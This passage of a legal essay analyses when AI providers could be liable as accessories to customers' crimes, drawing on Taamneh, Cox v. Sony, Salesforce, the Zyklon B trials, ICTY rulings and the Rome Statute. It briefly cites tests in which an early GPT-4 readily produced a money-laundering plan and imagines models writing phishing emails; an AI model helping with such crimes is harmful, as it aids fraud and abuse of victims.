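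The plaintiffs showed only a weak connection between the platforms and the nightclub attack. They did not allege that ISIS had used the platforms to plan it, or even that the gunman had an account. Most of their complaint also concerned things the companies had failed to do. Failing to stop a wrongdoer does not normally count as aiding him unless some other law imposes a duty to act, and Thomas found no duty requiring communications companies to cut off customers after discovering their illegal purposes. The companies treated ISIS as they treated a billion other users, in a relationship he called "arm's length, passive, and largely indifferent".

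The plaintiffs' best evidence of active help was the recommendations and the revenue. Thomas replied that the algorithms gave ISIS no special treatment, because they matched any content with any user likely to watch it. The plaintiffs did not state in their complaint how much Google had paid, and for all the Court could tell, it might have been only $50.

Thomas also explained that weaker proof of knowledge requires stronger proof of assistance, and vice versa. A court can more readily infer that someone meant to assist a terrorist group's attacks if he gave the group direct and extraordinary help. When the help is routine and remote, the plaintiff needs stronger proof that the company consciously took part. A plaintiff who seeks to hold a company responsible for everything a group does, without a link to a particular attack, must show that the company's help was "pervasive, systemic, and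 culpable".

Mentzer's *Reading Minds* argues that the opinion left the mental element unclear because it contains three different tests: knowledge alone, a true purpose, and an intent to facilitate. He proposes that lower courts put knowledge and assistance on an explicit sliding scale. This fits what Thomas wrote, and would protect ordinary business without excusing a company that gives extraordinary help. But it would be hard to apply in advance, because a provider's lawyer deciding whether to close an account would have to guess how much weight a judge would give to knowledge and to assistance.

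The Court said the result might have been different if a company had provided a routine service in an unusual way, sold goods so dangerous that supplying them to a terrorist group made an attack foreseeable, or deliberately promoted a particular group's content. An independent duty to act might also have mattered, though Thomas doubted that it would have turned such distant inaction into knowing and substantial help.

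The provider in Case A, which has only general knowledge, is in much the same position as Twitter in *Taamneh*. Case C is more favourable to the victims than *Taamneh* because the provider knows which account is committing the fraud and its model helped with that fraud directly.

### Rogue gun dealers

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025) applied this reasoning to physical goods. Mexico sued seven American gun manufacturers, arguing that they knowingly supplied dealers who sold to drug traffickers. A federal statute protects gun companies from most suits over criminal misuse of their products, unless the companies themselves knowingly break gun laws. The Volokh Conspiracy's *S. Ct. Unanimously Rejects Mexico's Lawsuit Against Smith & Wesson* (2025) explains that Mexico therefore had to allege aiding and abetting, because proof of negligence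 alone would not satisfy this exception. The statute doesn't cover AI companies, so a fraud victim could also try an ordinary negligence claim, which would concern the company's own carelessness and wouldn't require proof that it was an accessory.

Justice Elena Kagan, writing for a Court that was again unanimous, had "little doubt" that some dealers sold guns illegally and that the manufacturers knew it. But Mexico did not identify particular illegal sales or name the dealers it accused. The manufacturers sold to independent distributors, who sold to the dealers, and Mexico gave no reason to think that the manufacturers kept track of individual dealers. The manufacturers could have banned bulk sales or monitored dealers, but Kagan treated this as only a failure to stop other people's crimes, like the platforms' failure to remove ISIS accounts.

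Mexico also pointed to products such as a Colt pistol bearing the face of the revolutionary Emiliano Zapata. Kagan answered that many law-abiding Hispanic Americans might like it too. An AI company could make the same argument about almost any capability that criminals find useful, such as writing fluent emails in 50 languages.

One remark in the opinion is a problem for plaintiffs in Case C. Kagan wrote that even if the manufacturers had known which dealers were crooked, it was "far from clear" that supplying them on the same terms as everybody else could ever be aiding and abetting. She contrasted this with the morphine wholesaler in *Direct Sales*, which had pushed its customer to buy more. The remark wasn't necessary to the decision, and the Court applied the criminal law of aiding and abetting because of how the gun statute works. But the remark suggests that the Court might expect plaintiffs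 to show special treatment of the wrongdoer as well as specific knowledge.

### Cox and the 163,148 notices

In *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a defendant that had received far more specific warnings. Cox was an internet service provider with about 6 million subscribers. Sony and other record companies hired the firm MarkMonitor to detect illegal sharing of their songs. Over roughly two years, MarkMonitor sent Cox 163,148 notices, each identifying an internet address that somebody had used to infringe copyright. Cox could match every address to a subscriber's account.

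Cox sent warnings after the second infringement notice for an account, then suspended service, and considered termination after 13 notices. During the period, it terminated 32 subscribers for infringement and hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. Sony also had statements from Cox employees who were tired of the notices and preferred to keep the revenue. Cox answered that its warnings and suspensions had ended 98% of the infringement identified to it.

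A jury found Cox liable for infringing 10,017 works and awarded $1 billion. The federal appeals court set aside the damages and part of the verdict, but agreed that Cox was liable for contributing to its subscribers' infringement. It reasoned that supplying a product while knowing that the recipient will use it to infringe was enough for liability. *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* (Ochoa, 2026) explains that appeals courts had applied a version of this rule, requiring knowledge and a material contribution, for more than 50 years.

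All nine Supreme Court justices agreed that Cox should win. Justice Thomas, writing for seven of them in March 2026, held that a service provider is liable for a user's copyright infringement only if it intended its service to be used for infringement. A copyright owner can prove this intent only by showing that the provider induced the infringement by actively encouraging it through specific acts, or that the service is tailored to infringement, meaning it has no substantial or commercially significant lawful use.

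Thomas took these categories from two earlier cases. In 1984 the Court protected Sony when film studios sued it over the Betamax video recorder, because people could use the machine to record a show and watch it later as well as to pirate programmes. In 2005 it ruled that a jury could hold the file-sharing company Grokster liable because the company marketed its software as a tool for infringement. Cox fell into neither category, since it hadn't advertised its service for piracy and internet connections have many lawful uses. Knowing about the infringement and doing too little to prevent it did not make Cox liable.

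Sony also relied on a 1998 law that protects internet providers from copyright liability if they have a reasonable policy of terminating the accounts of repeat infringers. Sony argued that Congress would have had no reason to offer this protection if providers were never liable for continuing to serve known infringers. Thomas replied that the law creates a defence and imposes no liability of its own.

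Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, thought this made the 1998 law pointless. She described a customer who is cut off by one internet provider after years of piracy and asks another for a new connection. Under Thomas's rule, the second provider can sell him one without fear of liability.

Sotomayor would have applied the common law of aiding and abetting, including section 8A, which lets a court infer intent from near-certain knowledge. But she did not think Cox knew enough. A notice identified only a connection, and the infringer could have been anyone in the household or a neighbour with the Wi-Fi password. Cox also supplied hospitals, military bases and smaller internet companies with thousands of users. On those facts, she thought Cox was at most indifferent to infringement.

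Her legal rule is more persuasive than her application of it. Cox could be fairly sure that a household would use the next month's service for more infringement without knowing which teenager was downloading songs. But cutting off the connection would have punished everyone in the house, and Ochoa, who prefers her approach to the majority's, thinks that losing internet access is a disproportionate penalty for alleged infringement. The severity of that penalty may explain the result better than what Cox didn't know.

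For AI providers, this gap is often much narrower. A company that runs its own chatbot can usually connect a request to an account, and the request itself may describe the crime. If an investigator has read it, as in Case C, the company knows much more than Cox did. A company that supplies its model through a bank's customer service is in a position closer to Cox's when Cox sold connections to smaller internet companies. Sotomayor's test could therefore produce different results for the same model, depending on how the company sells it. Thomas's test would not, because it requires more than knowledge in every case.

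### How far Cox may travel

*Cox* is a copyright ruling. Thomas relied on the fact that the Copyright Act does not expressly make anyone liable for another person's infringement, and said the Court was reluctant to extend such liability beyond its precedents. That reasoning doesn't apply to the terrorism law in *Taamneh*, which expressly covers aiding and abetting. It doesn't apply to most claims by victims of fraud or violence either, because those usually arise under state tort law. State supreme courts have final authority over that law and can continue to apply section 876 unchanged.

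Lawyers for AI companies will cite the case anyway, with some justification. Thomas quoted a 1911 decision in which the Court said that a seller's "mere indifferent supposition or knowledge" of a buyer's unlawful plans was not enough. The 1911 Court was summarising cases about liquor sellers, and then relied on principles it considered common to every part of the law. A judge who already doubts that a supplier should be liable for its customers' crimes could find support in that passage.

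Ochoa expects the next dispute to be over trademarks. Under a 1982 Supreme Court decision, a company contributes to trademark infringement if it keeps supplying someone it "knows or has reason to know" is infringing. This test is even stricter on suppliers than the rule the Court rejected in *Cox*, and the Court did not mention it there. Vicarious liability also survives. It depends on whether a company could control the infringer and profited directly from the infringement, regardless of what the company knew.

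Ochoa mainly criticizes Thomas for treating a service like a product. Like a hardware dealer, Sony had no control over a Betamax after selling it, while a service provider can still act on what it learns later. AEI's *Sony Loss Strengthens Sony Standard in Cox ISP Copyright Decision* regards the same treatment as a useful clarification, because the Betamax rule now protects companies with continuing customer relationships. AEI describes the holding correctly, but Ochoa's view is better as a general theory of responsibility because a service provider can choose to stop helping a customer.

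Lower courts have already looked for limits to *Cox*. Frankfurt Kurnit's *How Courts Are Starting to Apply Cox* (2026) describes a suit by a photographer who had sent Twitter more than 100 notices about his pictures and alleged that the company ignored them. Six days after *Cox*, a federal judge in California let his claims proceed, noting that Cox had at least tried to discourage infringement. This is hard to reconcile with what Thomas wrote, because although Cox's warnings helped to show that it hadn't encouraged infringement, a company that ignores notices hasn't encouraged it either.

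In June, OpenAI told a federal judge in New York that the *Cox* ruling bars a contributory infringement claim by four news companies (Clough, 2026, *OpenAI Says High Court Curbed Some News Org IP Claims*). Professor Zvi Rosen, who drafted a brief supporting Sony, told MLex that such claims are weaker but still possible.

### Knew or should have known

Congress chose a lower mental standard for sex trafficking. Since 2008, victims have been able to sue anyone who knowingly benefits from taking part in a venture that they "knew or should have known" had engaged in trafficking. In *G.G. and Deanna Rose v. Salesforce.com, Inc* (2023), the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago, applied this law to a business software company.

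G.G. ran away from home at 13, and a trafficker advertised her on Backpage, a classified ads website. Federal prosecutors later charged Backpage's executives. Salesforce began working for Backpage in 2013. According to the complaint, it designed software for Backpage, met its managers at least five times to assess their needs, and helped them use customer data to market the site. Backpage wanted a duplicate system overseas in case the government seized it, and Salesforce allegedly provided the technical infrastructure. The trial court had dismissed the case, so the appeals judges had to assume that the allegations were true.

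A majority of the Seventh Circuit panel held that the federal trafficking statute sets a negligence standard. It reasoned that Salesforce should have known about the trafficking because law enforcement officials had publicly condemned its client Backpage for years, and because a consultant who studies a client's business learns what that business does. Salesforce objected that it had never heard of the plaintiff, G.G. Judge David Hamilton compared Salesforce to a contractor who builds a better brothel without meeting the women inside. He replied that requiring such knowledge would reward companies for helping bigger traffickers, because a supplier is less likely to know about any one victim when there are many.

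The court paired the low mental standard with a stricter conduct requirement. Hamilton assumed that selling off-the-shelf software, telephones or pizza to Backpage would not count as participation. Salesforce had gone further by maintaining a continuing relationship with Backpage and designing support for it. The court therefore protected neutral services through the conduct element, while the Supreme Court in *Taamneh* relied on conduct and mental state together.

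Goldman, in *The 7th Circuit's Section 230 Jurisprudence's Impact on FOSTA Cases*, calls the opinion "clearly wrong and garbled" and complains that the full court declined to rehear the case. An AI company could face a similar claim if it spent months adapting a model for a website notorious for trafficking. But the ruling applies to only one statute, and most fraud victims have no equivalent law to rely on.

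The provider in Case D has done for a security agency roughly what Salesforce allegedly did for Backpage, and the agency's record of torture is public. Those facts would give the victims a strong start under a "should have known" test. But the trafficking statute doesn't cover torture, and the question in *Cisco v. Doe* was whether torture victims can sue an accessory under federal law at all.

### Is a bespoke answer a neutral service?

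Many of these decisions distinguish between a neutral service and help adapted to the wrongdoer. Hamilton remarked that a tailored suit is different from a suit. This distinction is hard to apply to generative AI. A chatbot is available to everybody on the same terms, but it can write a phishing email for one fraudster, aimed at one victim, and revise it after the victim replies. It can do this without anyone at the provider having dealt with the fraudster.

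In *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?*, an early account of the problem, Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley (2023) emphasised that a language model can generate harmful material that appears nowhere in its training data, rather than simply passing on what somebody else wrote. They gave the example of a model built to help design cancer drugs, which might also produce instructions for a new neurotoxin. They also cited tests in which an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4 readily answered a request for a step-by-step plan to launder money. But they found "many roadblocks" to holding anyone liable for what a model writes, including the question of whose state of mind counts. They opposed both blanket immunity and broad liability, and wanted courts to consider how each system works.

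*Taamneh* is a weaker comparison for AI providers because their systems generate new content. ISIS wrote the propaganda that the platforms carried, but an AI provider's system can write a fraudster's phishing email, correct it and suggest a better subject line. Justice Thomas's description of the platforms as having "stood back and watched" fits such a provider poorly. Under the *Halberstam* factors, the amount and kind of help would count heavily against the provider, as would its duration if the fraudster used the model for weeks.

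Since 2023, courts have given the word "tailored" more precise but conflicting meanings. In *Cox*, a service is tailored only if it has no substantial lawful use. In *Salesforce*, the word describes a relationship in which the supplier's staff learned what a particular customer needed and built it. A general-purpose chatbot that writes a phishing email on request meets neither definition. Quinn Emanuel's *Today's Decision on Cox Communications v. Sony Music* therefore concludes that, without other facts, new generative AI tools probably neither induce infringement nor are tailored to it. The law firm adds that a company's direct liability for its model's outputs is a separate, unsettled question. If a court decided that the output was the company's own infringement, the company would be a principal, and its knowledge of the customer's plans would matter much less.

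Publishers Weekly's *SCOTUS's Cox Ruling May Open New Door for Publishers Fighting AI LLMs* suggests that plaintiffs may argue that the goal of generative AI, producing text indistinguishable from an author's, is the purposeful inducement that *Cox* requires. This argument seems weak, because writing in someone's style is often lawful and Thomas required specific acts that encourage infringement. A more promising approach is to look for a part of a general product that was built for infringement. Arnold & Porter's *Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Copyright Liability in Cox* (2026) warns that an AI company could still face liability if it built workflows specifically for unauthorised copying.

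A federal judge in California accepted a similar argument in May 2026. Frankfurt Kurnit reports that authors sued the chipmaker NVIDIA over its toolkit for building language models. The toolkit as a whole has many lawful uses, but NVIDIA had allegedly included scripts that served only to download and prepare a dataset containing pirated books. The judge examined the scripts separately and allowed the claim to continue because, as the plaintiffs described them, the scripts had no lawful use.

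The smallest part of a service that a court examines separately should be something the provider's own staff designed, such as a specialised version of a model, a set of standing instructions or an advertised feature. If a court could examine a single answer, almost any successful request for a phishing email would produce something with no lawful use, and every provider would lose every case. That goes too far, because NVIDIA's employees allegedly chose to write those scripts, while nobody at an AI company chose to write the email. The specialised model in Case D therefore deserves separate examination, although it might also have lawful uses.

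Tailoring a service to a customer has usually been good evidence that the provider knew what the customer was doing, as well as that it helped. Salesforce's consultants, for example, could hardly design software for Backpage without learning what its business was. A chatbot's tailored answer is much weaker evidence of knowledge, just as it is weak evidence of purpose in a criminal case. Such an answer should therefore count as substantial assistance, but a plaintiff needs separate evidence of what people at the company knew.

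On the sliding scale in *Taamneh*, the provider in Case A has given strong help to many frauds but knows only that frauds happen. That general knowledge should not be enough for liability, because otherwise every general-purpose model would make its provider an accessory. In Case B the help is just as strong, and the unread flag is evidence that the company should have known about the fraud. A negligence standard would cover that, but section 876 ordinarily would not. Case C is the victims' strongest case because it combines direct help with specific knowledge. The provider would mainly rely on Kagan's remark about supplying known wrongdoers on the same terms as other customers. A court applying state law could answer that the gun manufacturers sold identical guns to distributors, while this company's system kept writing new material for a fraud that its own investigator had confirmed.

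A company's safeguards are also evidence of its intent. Cox could point to its warnings and suspensions as evidence that it hadn't encouraged infringement, and a provider whose model refuses most fraudulent requests can point to those refusals in the same way. A lack of safeguards is weaker evidence that a company did encourage wrongdoing. In *Grokster*, the Court treated the absence of filters as evidence of unlawful intent only in combination with other facts, such as the company's pursuit of users from Napster, an earlier file-sharing service that had lost in court. The provider in Case E advertised to criminals that its model has no safeguards, so a plaintiff can use both the advertisement and the missing safeguards as evidence of its intent.

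## Aiding and abetting in international criminal law

The torture in Case D may be an international crime as well as a domestic one. Torture is a crime against humanity if it forms part of a widespread or systematic attack on civilians, and a war crime if connected with an armed conflict. People who help with such crimes can also be guilty, and international courts have mostly held that a helper need only know about the crime. But the treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC) uses both "purpose" and "knowledge", in neighbouring paragraphs.

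### The sellers of Zyklon B

In March 1946 a British military court in Hamburg tried Bruno Tesch, the owner of a pest-control firm, his deputy, Karl Weinbacher, and the firm's senior technician, Joachim Drosihn. The firm was the exclusive agent east of the Elbe for Zyklon B, a poison gas used mainly to kill lice. The SS also used it to murder prisoners. By early 1944 nearly two tons a month were going to Auschwitz. According to *The Zyklon B Case*, the official law report, prosecutors charged the men with supplying the gas "well knowing" that the SS would use it to kill people, but did not allege that the men wanted anyone to die.

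A former bookkeeper testified that he had seen a travel report in which Tesch suggested gassing Jews the way his firm gassed vermin, and offered to train the SS. A stenographer said Tesch had told her about the gassings and seemed as shocked as she was. The evidence against Weinbacher was less direct. He ran the firm while Tesch travelled, for up to 200 days a year, and could read the reports and accounts. The judge advocate, who advised the court on the law, said the real strength of the case against both men lay in the general conditions of the firm and in how unlikely it was that competent businessmen had missed what was going on.

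Tesch's lawyer argued that supplying a product with legitimate uses was not a war crime, even if the supplier knew something of its misuse. Weinbacher's lawyer added that killing people took far less gas than killing insects, so the size of the orders gave no sign of misuse. The court convicted both men, who were hanged, but acquitted Drosihn. The judge advocate had told the court that Drosihn could not be guilty, however much he knew, if he could neither influence nor prevent the deliveries.

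The court gave no reasons, so the case is good authority for the charge but much weaker authority on the details. American tribunals at Nuremberg gave long reasons in their trials of businessmen, but their reasoning was not consistent.

One of those trials involved three directors of the chemical company I.G. Farben who sat on the supervisory board of Degesch, which sold the same gas, Zyklon B. In 1948 the judges acquitted them of complicity in the gassings because crowded camps needed a lot of insecticide, so large shipments did not prove that the directors knew about the killing. Knowledge was the issue in both trials, but the Hamburg court had the bookkeeper's testimony as well as the sales figures.

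In 1947 a tribunal convicted the industrialist Friedrich Flick of supporting a criminal organisation. He had given large sums to Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, and the tribunal found that he must have known about the organisation's crimes. The judges thought it immaterial whether the SS had spent the money on salaries or lethal gas. But in 1949 another tribunal acquitted the banker Karl Rasche over loans to SS businesses that used slave labour. Although it accepted that a banker of his experience would have known what the loans were for, it compared lending money to selling any other commodity and was not prepared to call such loans a crime.

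Rasche's acquittal is hard to reconcile with the view that knowledge was always enough for a conviction. The best explanation is probably that a loan is further removed from the crime than a canister of gas. If so, providing a model that sorts a population register into lists of people to arrest is more like supplying the gas, while providing one that drafts the same agency's press releases is more like making the loan.

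### What the accessory must know

The modern test comes from *Prosecutor v. Anto Furundzija* (1998), a judgment of the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. Furundžija, who commanded a Bosnian Croat unit called the Jokers, interrogated a Muslim woman while another soldier raped her. The judges looked to the post-war trials to decide what made someone an accessory. They observed that the prosecutors in Hamburg had not tried to prove that Tesch meant to assist in killing. Tesch aimed to sell insecticide at a profit, and he was guilty because he knew what the buyer would do with it.

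They concluded that an accessory is someone whose practical help, encouragement or moral support has "a substantial effect" on the crime, and who knows that it assists the crime. IRMCT's *Aiding and abetting*, a digest of rulings kept by the court that took over the tribunal's remaining work, traces how the appeal judges developed this test. In the case of Tihomir Blaškić, a Bosnian Croat general, the trial judges had also required the helper to intend to assist, or at least to accept assistance as a foreseeable result. In 2004 the appeal judges called this a mistake, because knowledge was enough.

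The accessory must know the "essential elements" of the principal's crime, including the principal's state of mind, but need not know every detail. If he is aware that one of several crimes will probably take place, and one of them does, he is guilty of assisting it. This is a looser standard than practical certainty. The Special Court for Sierra Leone went further, accepting awareness of a "substantial likelihood" that one's acts would assist a crime. A brief in that court's *Prosecutor v. Taylor* defended the wording with an example from the tribunal for Lebanon, of someone who gives a gun to a well-known thug knowing that the thug is at least reasonably likely to use it. The Sierra Leone standard is close to recklessness, and it would make Case D much easier to prosecute, since an agency with a record of torture is in much the same position as the thug.

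Some crimes require a special intent. The best known is genocide, whose perpetrator must intend to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group, in whole or in part. In 2004 the Yugoslavia tribunal's appeal judges held that someone who aids genocide must know of the perpetrator's genocidal intent but need not share it. The case concerned Radislav Krstić, a Bosnian Serb general who had allowed others to use his troops and resources in the killings at Srebrenica. The judges had already applied the same rule to persecution, where the accessory must know that the perpetrator is choosing victims because of, for example, their religion.

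So an AI company's engineer who knew that a militia was using a model to plan killings, but believed the militia only wanted the victims' land, could be an accessory to murder as a crime against humanity but not to genocide. Outsiders can seldom be sure of a killer's special intent, but users may state theirs in messages to a model, and anyone at the company who read those messages would have unusually good evidence of it.

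### The dispute over specific direction

For a time, the tribunal made suppliers much harder to convict without changing the knowledge test. Momčilo Perišić was chief of staff of the Yugoslav Army, which supplied the Bosnian Serb army with weapons, fuel and officers while it besieged Sarajevo and later carried out the massacre at Srebrenica. The trial judges sentenced him to 27 years. In February 2013 the appeal judges acquitted him because the prosecution had not shown that he had "specifically directed" the aid towards the crimes.

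The language of specific direction came from a 1999 judgment in the case of Duško Tadić, which used it to distinguish an accessory from a member of a joint criminal plan. In *Perišić* the judges made it a separate part of the conduct element. According to IRMCT's *Specific direction*, they reasoned that direction is obvious when the helper is at the scene, so it need not be discussed. When the helper is far away, prosecutors must prove a direct link between his aid and the crimes. "General assistance which could be used for both lawful and unlawful activities" will usually not be enough, and neither will knowledge of the crimes, although that knowledge can count as circumstantial evidence. On this reasoning, one army can help another fight a war without its commanders becoming accessories to every crime the other army commits.

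Judge Liu Daqun dissented. He thought aid on this scale was a prime example of what the law of aiding and abetting should cover. The precedents also gave the majority less support than it suggested. Of 34 cases discussed in the Open Society Justice Initiative's *Case Watch*, 14 repeated the *Tadić* wording and another 14 did not mention specific direction or any equivalent.

The new rule lasted less than a year. In September 2013 the appeal judges of the Special Court for Sierra Leone upheld the conviction of Charles Taylor, the former president of Liberia, who had sent arms and ammunition to rebels notorious for mutilating civilians. They found that customary international law, the unwritten law that binds all states, does not require specific direction. In January 2014 a different panel of the Yugoslavia tribunal's own appeal judges agreed, and "unequivocally" rejected the approach in *Perišić*,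 with one judge dissenting. Their case, *Šainović*, concerned the expulsion of Albanians from Kosovo. The prosecutor then asked the tribunal to reconsider Perišić's acquittal, as the American Society of International Law reported. The tribunal refused, so the acquittal stood.

*Perišić* is much more favourable than *Šainović* to sellers of products with both lawful and unlawful uses. Suppose an AI company discovers that an army is using its chatbot to plan the expulsion of villagers, as well as for payroll and translation. A subscription is general assistance, so under *Perišić* the staff would have a strong defence even if they knew exactly how the army was using the chatbot. Under *Šainović* they would be at risk if they kept supplying it and its help had a substantial effect on the expulsions. The distinction matters less in Case D, where the provider adapted the model, because prosecutors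 could examine what the engineers had adapted it to do. A tool for choosing whom to interrogate would look far more like directed aid than a tool for visa applications.

The *Perišić* judges addressed the Zyklon B case in a footnote, pointing to evidence that the defendants had arranged for the SS to learn how to kill people with the gas. Such an arrangement would be specific direction, but the evidence for it, a travel report, concerned Tesch. Nobody produced evidence that Weinbacher had arranged any such training, yet he was also convicted and hanged. His conviction is difficult to explain unless knowledge and substantial help are enough.

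The worry behind *Perišić* was reasonable. Governments often arm allies knowing that some of those allies' soldiers commit war crimes, and few people think every defence minister who does so is a war criminal. But under *Šainović*, prosecutors must still prove that the minister knew he was assisting particular crimes and that his aid had a substantial effect on them. Those requirements also protect the provider in Case A. Requiring specific direction as well would add protection mainly for the suppliers with the weakest claim to it, those who know exactly what they are helping with.

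### Three readings of "purpose"

These tribunals applied customary law, but the ICC applies its own treaty, the Rome Statute of 1998. Article 25(3)(c) covers a person who aids a crime "for the purpose of facilitating" it. The wording resembles the *Model Penal Code*'s, and lawyers disagree about how much this purpose requirement protects a supplier who only wants to be paid.

The narrowest reading requires that facilitating the crime be the helper's sole or main aim. Tesch would be acquitted under it because his aim was profit. Hardly anyone defends this reading openly, and the word "sole" does not appear in the article. Usually a company's lawyers just assume it when they argue that a business seeking profit cannot also have had a criminal purpose.

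Others accept that the crime can be one aim among several. Doug Cassel, an American human rights lawyer, argued in 2008 that a man who knowingly sells gas to the operator of a gas chamber may want the killing to continue so that the operator keeps buying. This argument depends on the crime driving the sales. If Weinbacher's lawyer was right that nearly all the gas was used to kill lice, Tesch's income barely depended on murder. An AI company that charges an agency a flat fee, whatever the agency does with the model, has even less financial interest in any crimes the agency commits.

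The broadest reading treats certainty as a form of intent. Article 30 of the Rome Statute, which sets the default mental element, says that a person intends a consequence if he means to cause it or is aware that it will occur in the ordinary course of events. The law professor James Stewart has defended a similar reading, in which the helper must mean to do the act that helps but need only be aware of the crime that follows. On this reading Tesch, who was convicted in Hamburg, would also be guilty under the Rome Statute.

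In 2011, judges at the International Criminal Court (ICC) said in the case of Callixte Mbarushimana, a Rwandan rebel leader living in Paris, that knowledge is not enough under article 25(3)(c) of the Rome Statute. In 2016, in a case about bribed witnesses, trial judges held that the helper must aim to facilitate the offence, but that this higher standard applies to the facilitation and not to the offence itself. The two rulings leave unclear whether a seller who is indifferent to his customer's crime is liable. *Securing justice for cyber-enabled international crimes*, a paper for the think tank Chatham House by Wilmshurst, Moynihan and van Benthem (2026), calls the ICC's requirement "rather high" compared with the English rule.

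The text best supports the reading that the crime need only be one of the accomplice's aims. The drafters used "purpose" in one paragraph and "knowledge" in the next, so the words presumably mean different things, and the certainty reading comes close to merging them. Under that first reading, Tesch might still be convicted because he offered to train the SS, but Weinbacher probably could not be, at least under the "purpose" paragraph.

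### Knowing what a group intends

Article 25(3)(d) covers anyone who "in any other way" contributes to a crime by a group of people acting with a common purpose. The contribution must be intentional, and the contributor must either aim to further the group's criminal activity or, under subparagraph (ii), know that the group intends to commit the crime. The contributor need not belong to the group. Wilmshurst and colleagues quote the Court's 2024 judgment in the *Al Hassan* case, which held that "it cannot be just any contribution" but set no further threshold.

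In 2014 the Court convicted Germain Katanga, a Congolese militia leader, on this basis. He had helped to get weapons to fighters who then massacred civilians in the village of Bogoro. The judges found that he knew what the fighters intended. They also held that prosecutors must prove this knowledge for each crime, so knowing that a group is generally criminal is not enough.

This paragraph would cover Weinbacher, and it is the greatest risk in the Statute for the people behind an AI system. But it applies only to those who contribute to the crimes of a group with a common criminal purpose. A lone customer is not a group, and a security agency with thousands of employees and many lawful tasks may not have such a purpose, although its interrogation unit might. In Case D, the agency's record does not by itself prove that the engineers or executives knew what the unit intended.

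The paragraph on miscellaneous contributions is easier to satisfy than the one on aiding. One justification is that helping an organised group is more dangerous than helping one person. Another explanation is that the drafters borrowed the language from a 1997 treaty on terrorist bombings, whose negotiators had already agreed on it for that treaty.

### The prosecutor's policy on cyber-enabled crimes

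The ICC Office of the Prosecutor's *Draft Policy on Cyber-Enabled Crimes under the Rome Statute*, published for comment in March 2025, suggests that article 25(3)(d) "might be especially effective" against people who facilitate such crimes. Its examples include operators who use electronic surveillance to find victims for a military unit, and people who fund malware. It also describes persecution carried out partly through mass surveillance of an ethnic or religious group's daily life. AI models could do this kind of surveillance.

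The final policy followed on 3 December 2025. According to GMA Network, a Philippine broadcaster, it says the office is ready to pursue "both the perpetrators and the facilitators" of cyber-enabled crimes under the Statute. Neither statement singles out AI companies. On AI, the draft says only that the usual principles apply, including the need for a guilty mind, even where autonomous tools act in ways their designers did not foresee. ICCBA, the association of lawyers who practise before the Court, wanted more on how article 25 works when AI systems influence human decisions.

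Rethinking SLIC's *The easy way out* criticises the preference for article 25(3)(d) on the grounds that the policy gives no example in which this paragraph would work better than ordinary aiding and abetting, and that the Court's judges treat the paragraph as residual, for contributions that the earlier ones do not cover. The first objection is fair, but the second is weaker, because the earlier paragraphs do not cover a supplier who knows what a group intends but does not share its purpose.

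Wilmshurst and colleagues doubt that the heads of social media platforms would usually have the purpose that article 25(3)(c) requires, even if their algorithms amplified calls for violence. They would expect the answer to differ for the head of a domestic provider that an authoritarian leader had set up to serve the regime's criminal policies. Just Security's *Securing Justice for Cyber-Enabled International Crimes* warns companies that sell cloud storage, security or AI tools to armed forces to consider the risk of complicity before they sign contracts.

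### People, not companies

The ICC can try only human beings, not companies or AI models, so a prosecutor there would have to find a person at the AI company who had the required state of mind. National courts can also try international crimes, and some can charge companies, as French judges did with the cement maker Lafarge.

Drosihn's acquittal shows how hard it could be to convict anyone at a large AI company. The investigator who reads an agency's messages may have no power to end its contract, while the executive who can end it may never have seen them. The investigator would have Drosihn's defence, and the executive would deny knowing anything. Tesch and Weinbacher ran a small firm where both could see the orders and stop them. To convict an executive of a modern AI company, prosecutors would need evidence of an email or meeting in which somebody told the executive about the messages.

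Under Article 28 of the Statute, civilian superiors are responsible for crimes by subordinates under their effective control if they knew of the crimes, or "consciously disregarded information" that clearly indicated them, and failed to act. An executive who ignored a clear internal warning could meet that mental standard without having known for certain. But the agency's interrogators are his customers, not his subordinates, so prosecutors would first have to show that his own engineers were guilty, and then that he had failed to stop them.

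## Corporate complicity in atrocities abroad

The International Criminal Court can't try companies, but for about thirty years victims of atrocities could sue them in American federal courts under the Alien Tort Statute. This 1789 law lets foreigners bring civil claims for wrongs "committed in violation of the law of nations". It doesn't mention accessories, so judges had to decide whether a company that helped a brutal government was liable if it knew about the brutality, or only if it wanted the brutality to happen. They never agreed, and in June 2026 the Supreme Court ended nearly all of these suits without answering the question. Meanwhile, European courts have convicted suppliers whose only motive seems to have been money.

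### A pipeline and a set of identity papers

In the 1990s the Californian oil company Unocal had a share in a gas pipeline across southern Myanmar. Soldiers guarded the route, and villagers said that the soldiers forced them to work on the project and murdered and raped people. The villagers had evidence that the pipeline's owners had in effect hired the army, and that company staff used maps and photographs to show officers where to build helipads and post guards. Unocal had also received warnings, including one in 1995 from a consultant and former American military attaché, who said that soldiers were driving families off land along the route and using forced labour.

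In 2002 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled that most of the claims against Unocal could go to trial. The panel held that knowingly giving practical help was enough for liability if the help had a substantial effect on the crime. Knowledge included what the company should have known, so Unocal could not defend itself by saying it had doubted its consultant. The court then agreed to rehear the case with more judges, which set aside the ruling, and Unocal settled before they decided.

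The next major case, *Khulumani v. Barclay National Bank*, concerned several dozen companies that had supplied or financed South Africa's apartheid government. In 2007 the Second Circuit allowed claims for aiding and abetting, but its judges disagreed about what the victims had to prove, as the court recalled in *The Presbyterian Church of Sudan v. Talisman Energy, Inc* (2009). Judge Peter Hall would have used the knowledge test of ordinary American tort law. Judge Robert Katzmann would have required proof of purpose, and Judge Edward Korman, who dissented on other points, agreed that purpose was required.

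Katzmann started from *Sosa v. Alvarez-Machain*, the 2004 case in which the Supreme Court told judges to enforce only international rules about as definite and widely accepted as the old ban on piracy. Under every authority he found, someone who helped with an atrocity on purpose would be liable. Under some, knowing help would also be enough, but the Rome Statute required purpose, so he adopted purpose as the standard nobody disputed. That is a reasonable way for a cautious judge to choose a rule, but the result is weak evidence of what international law requires of suppliers, because he was looking for the narrowest version that everyone shares.

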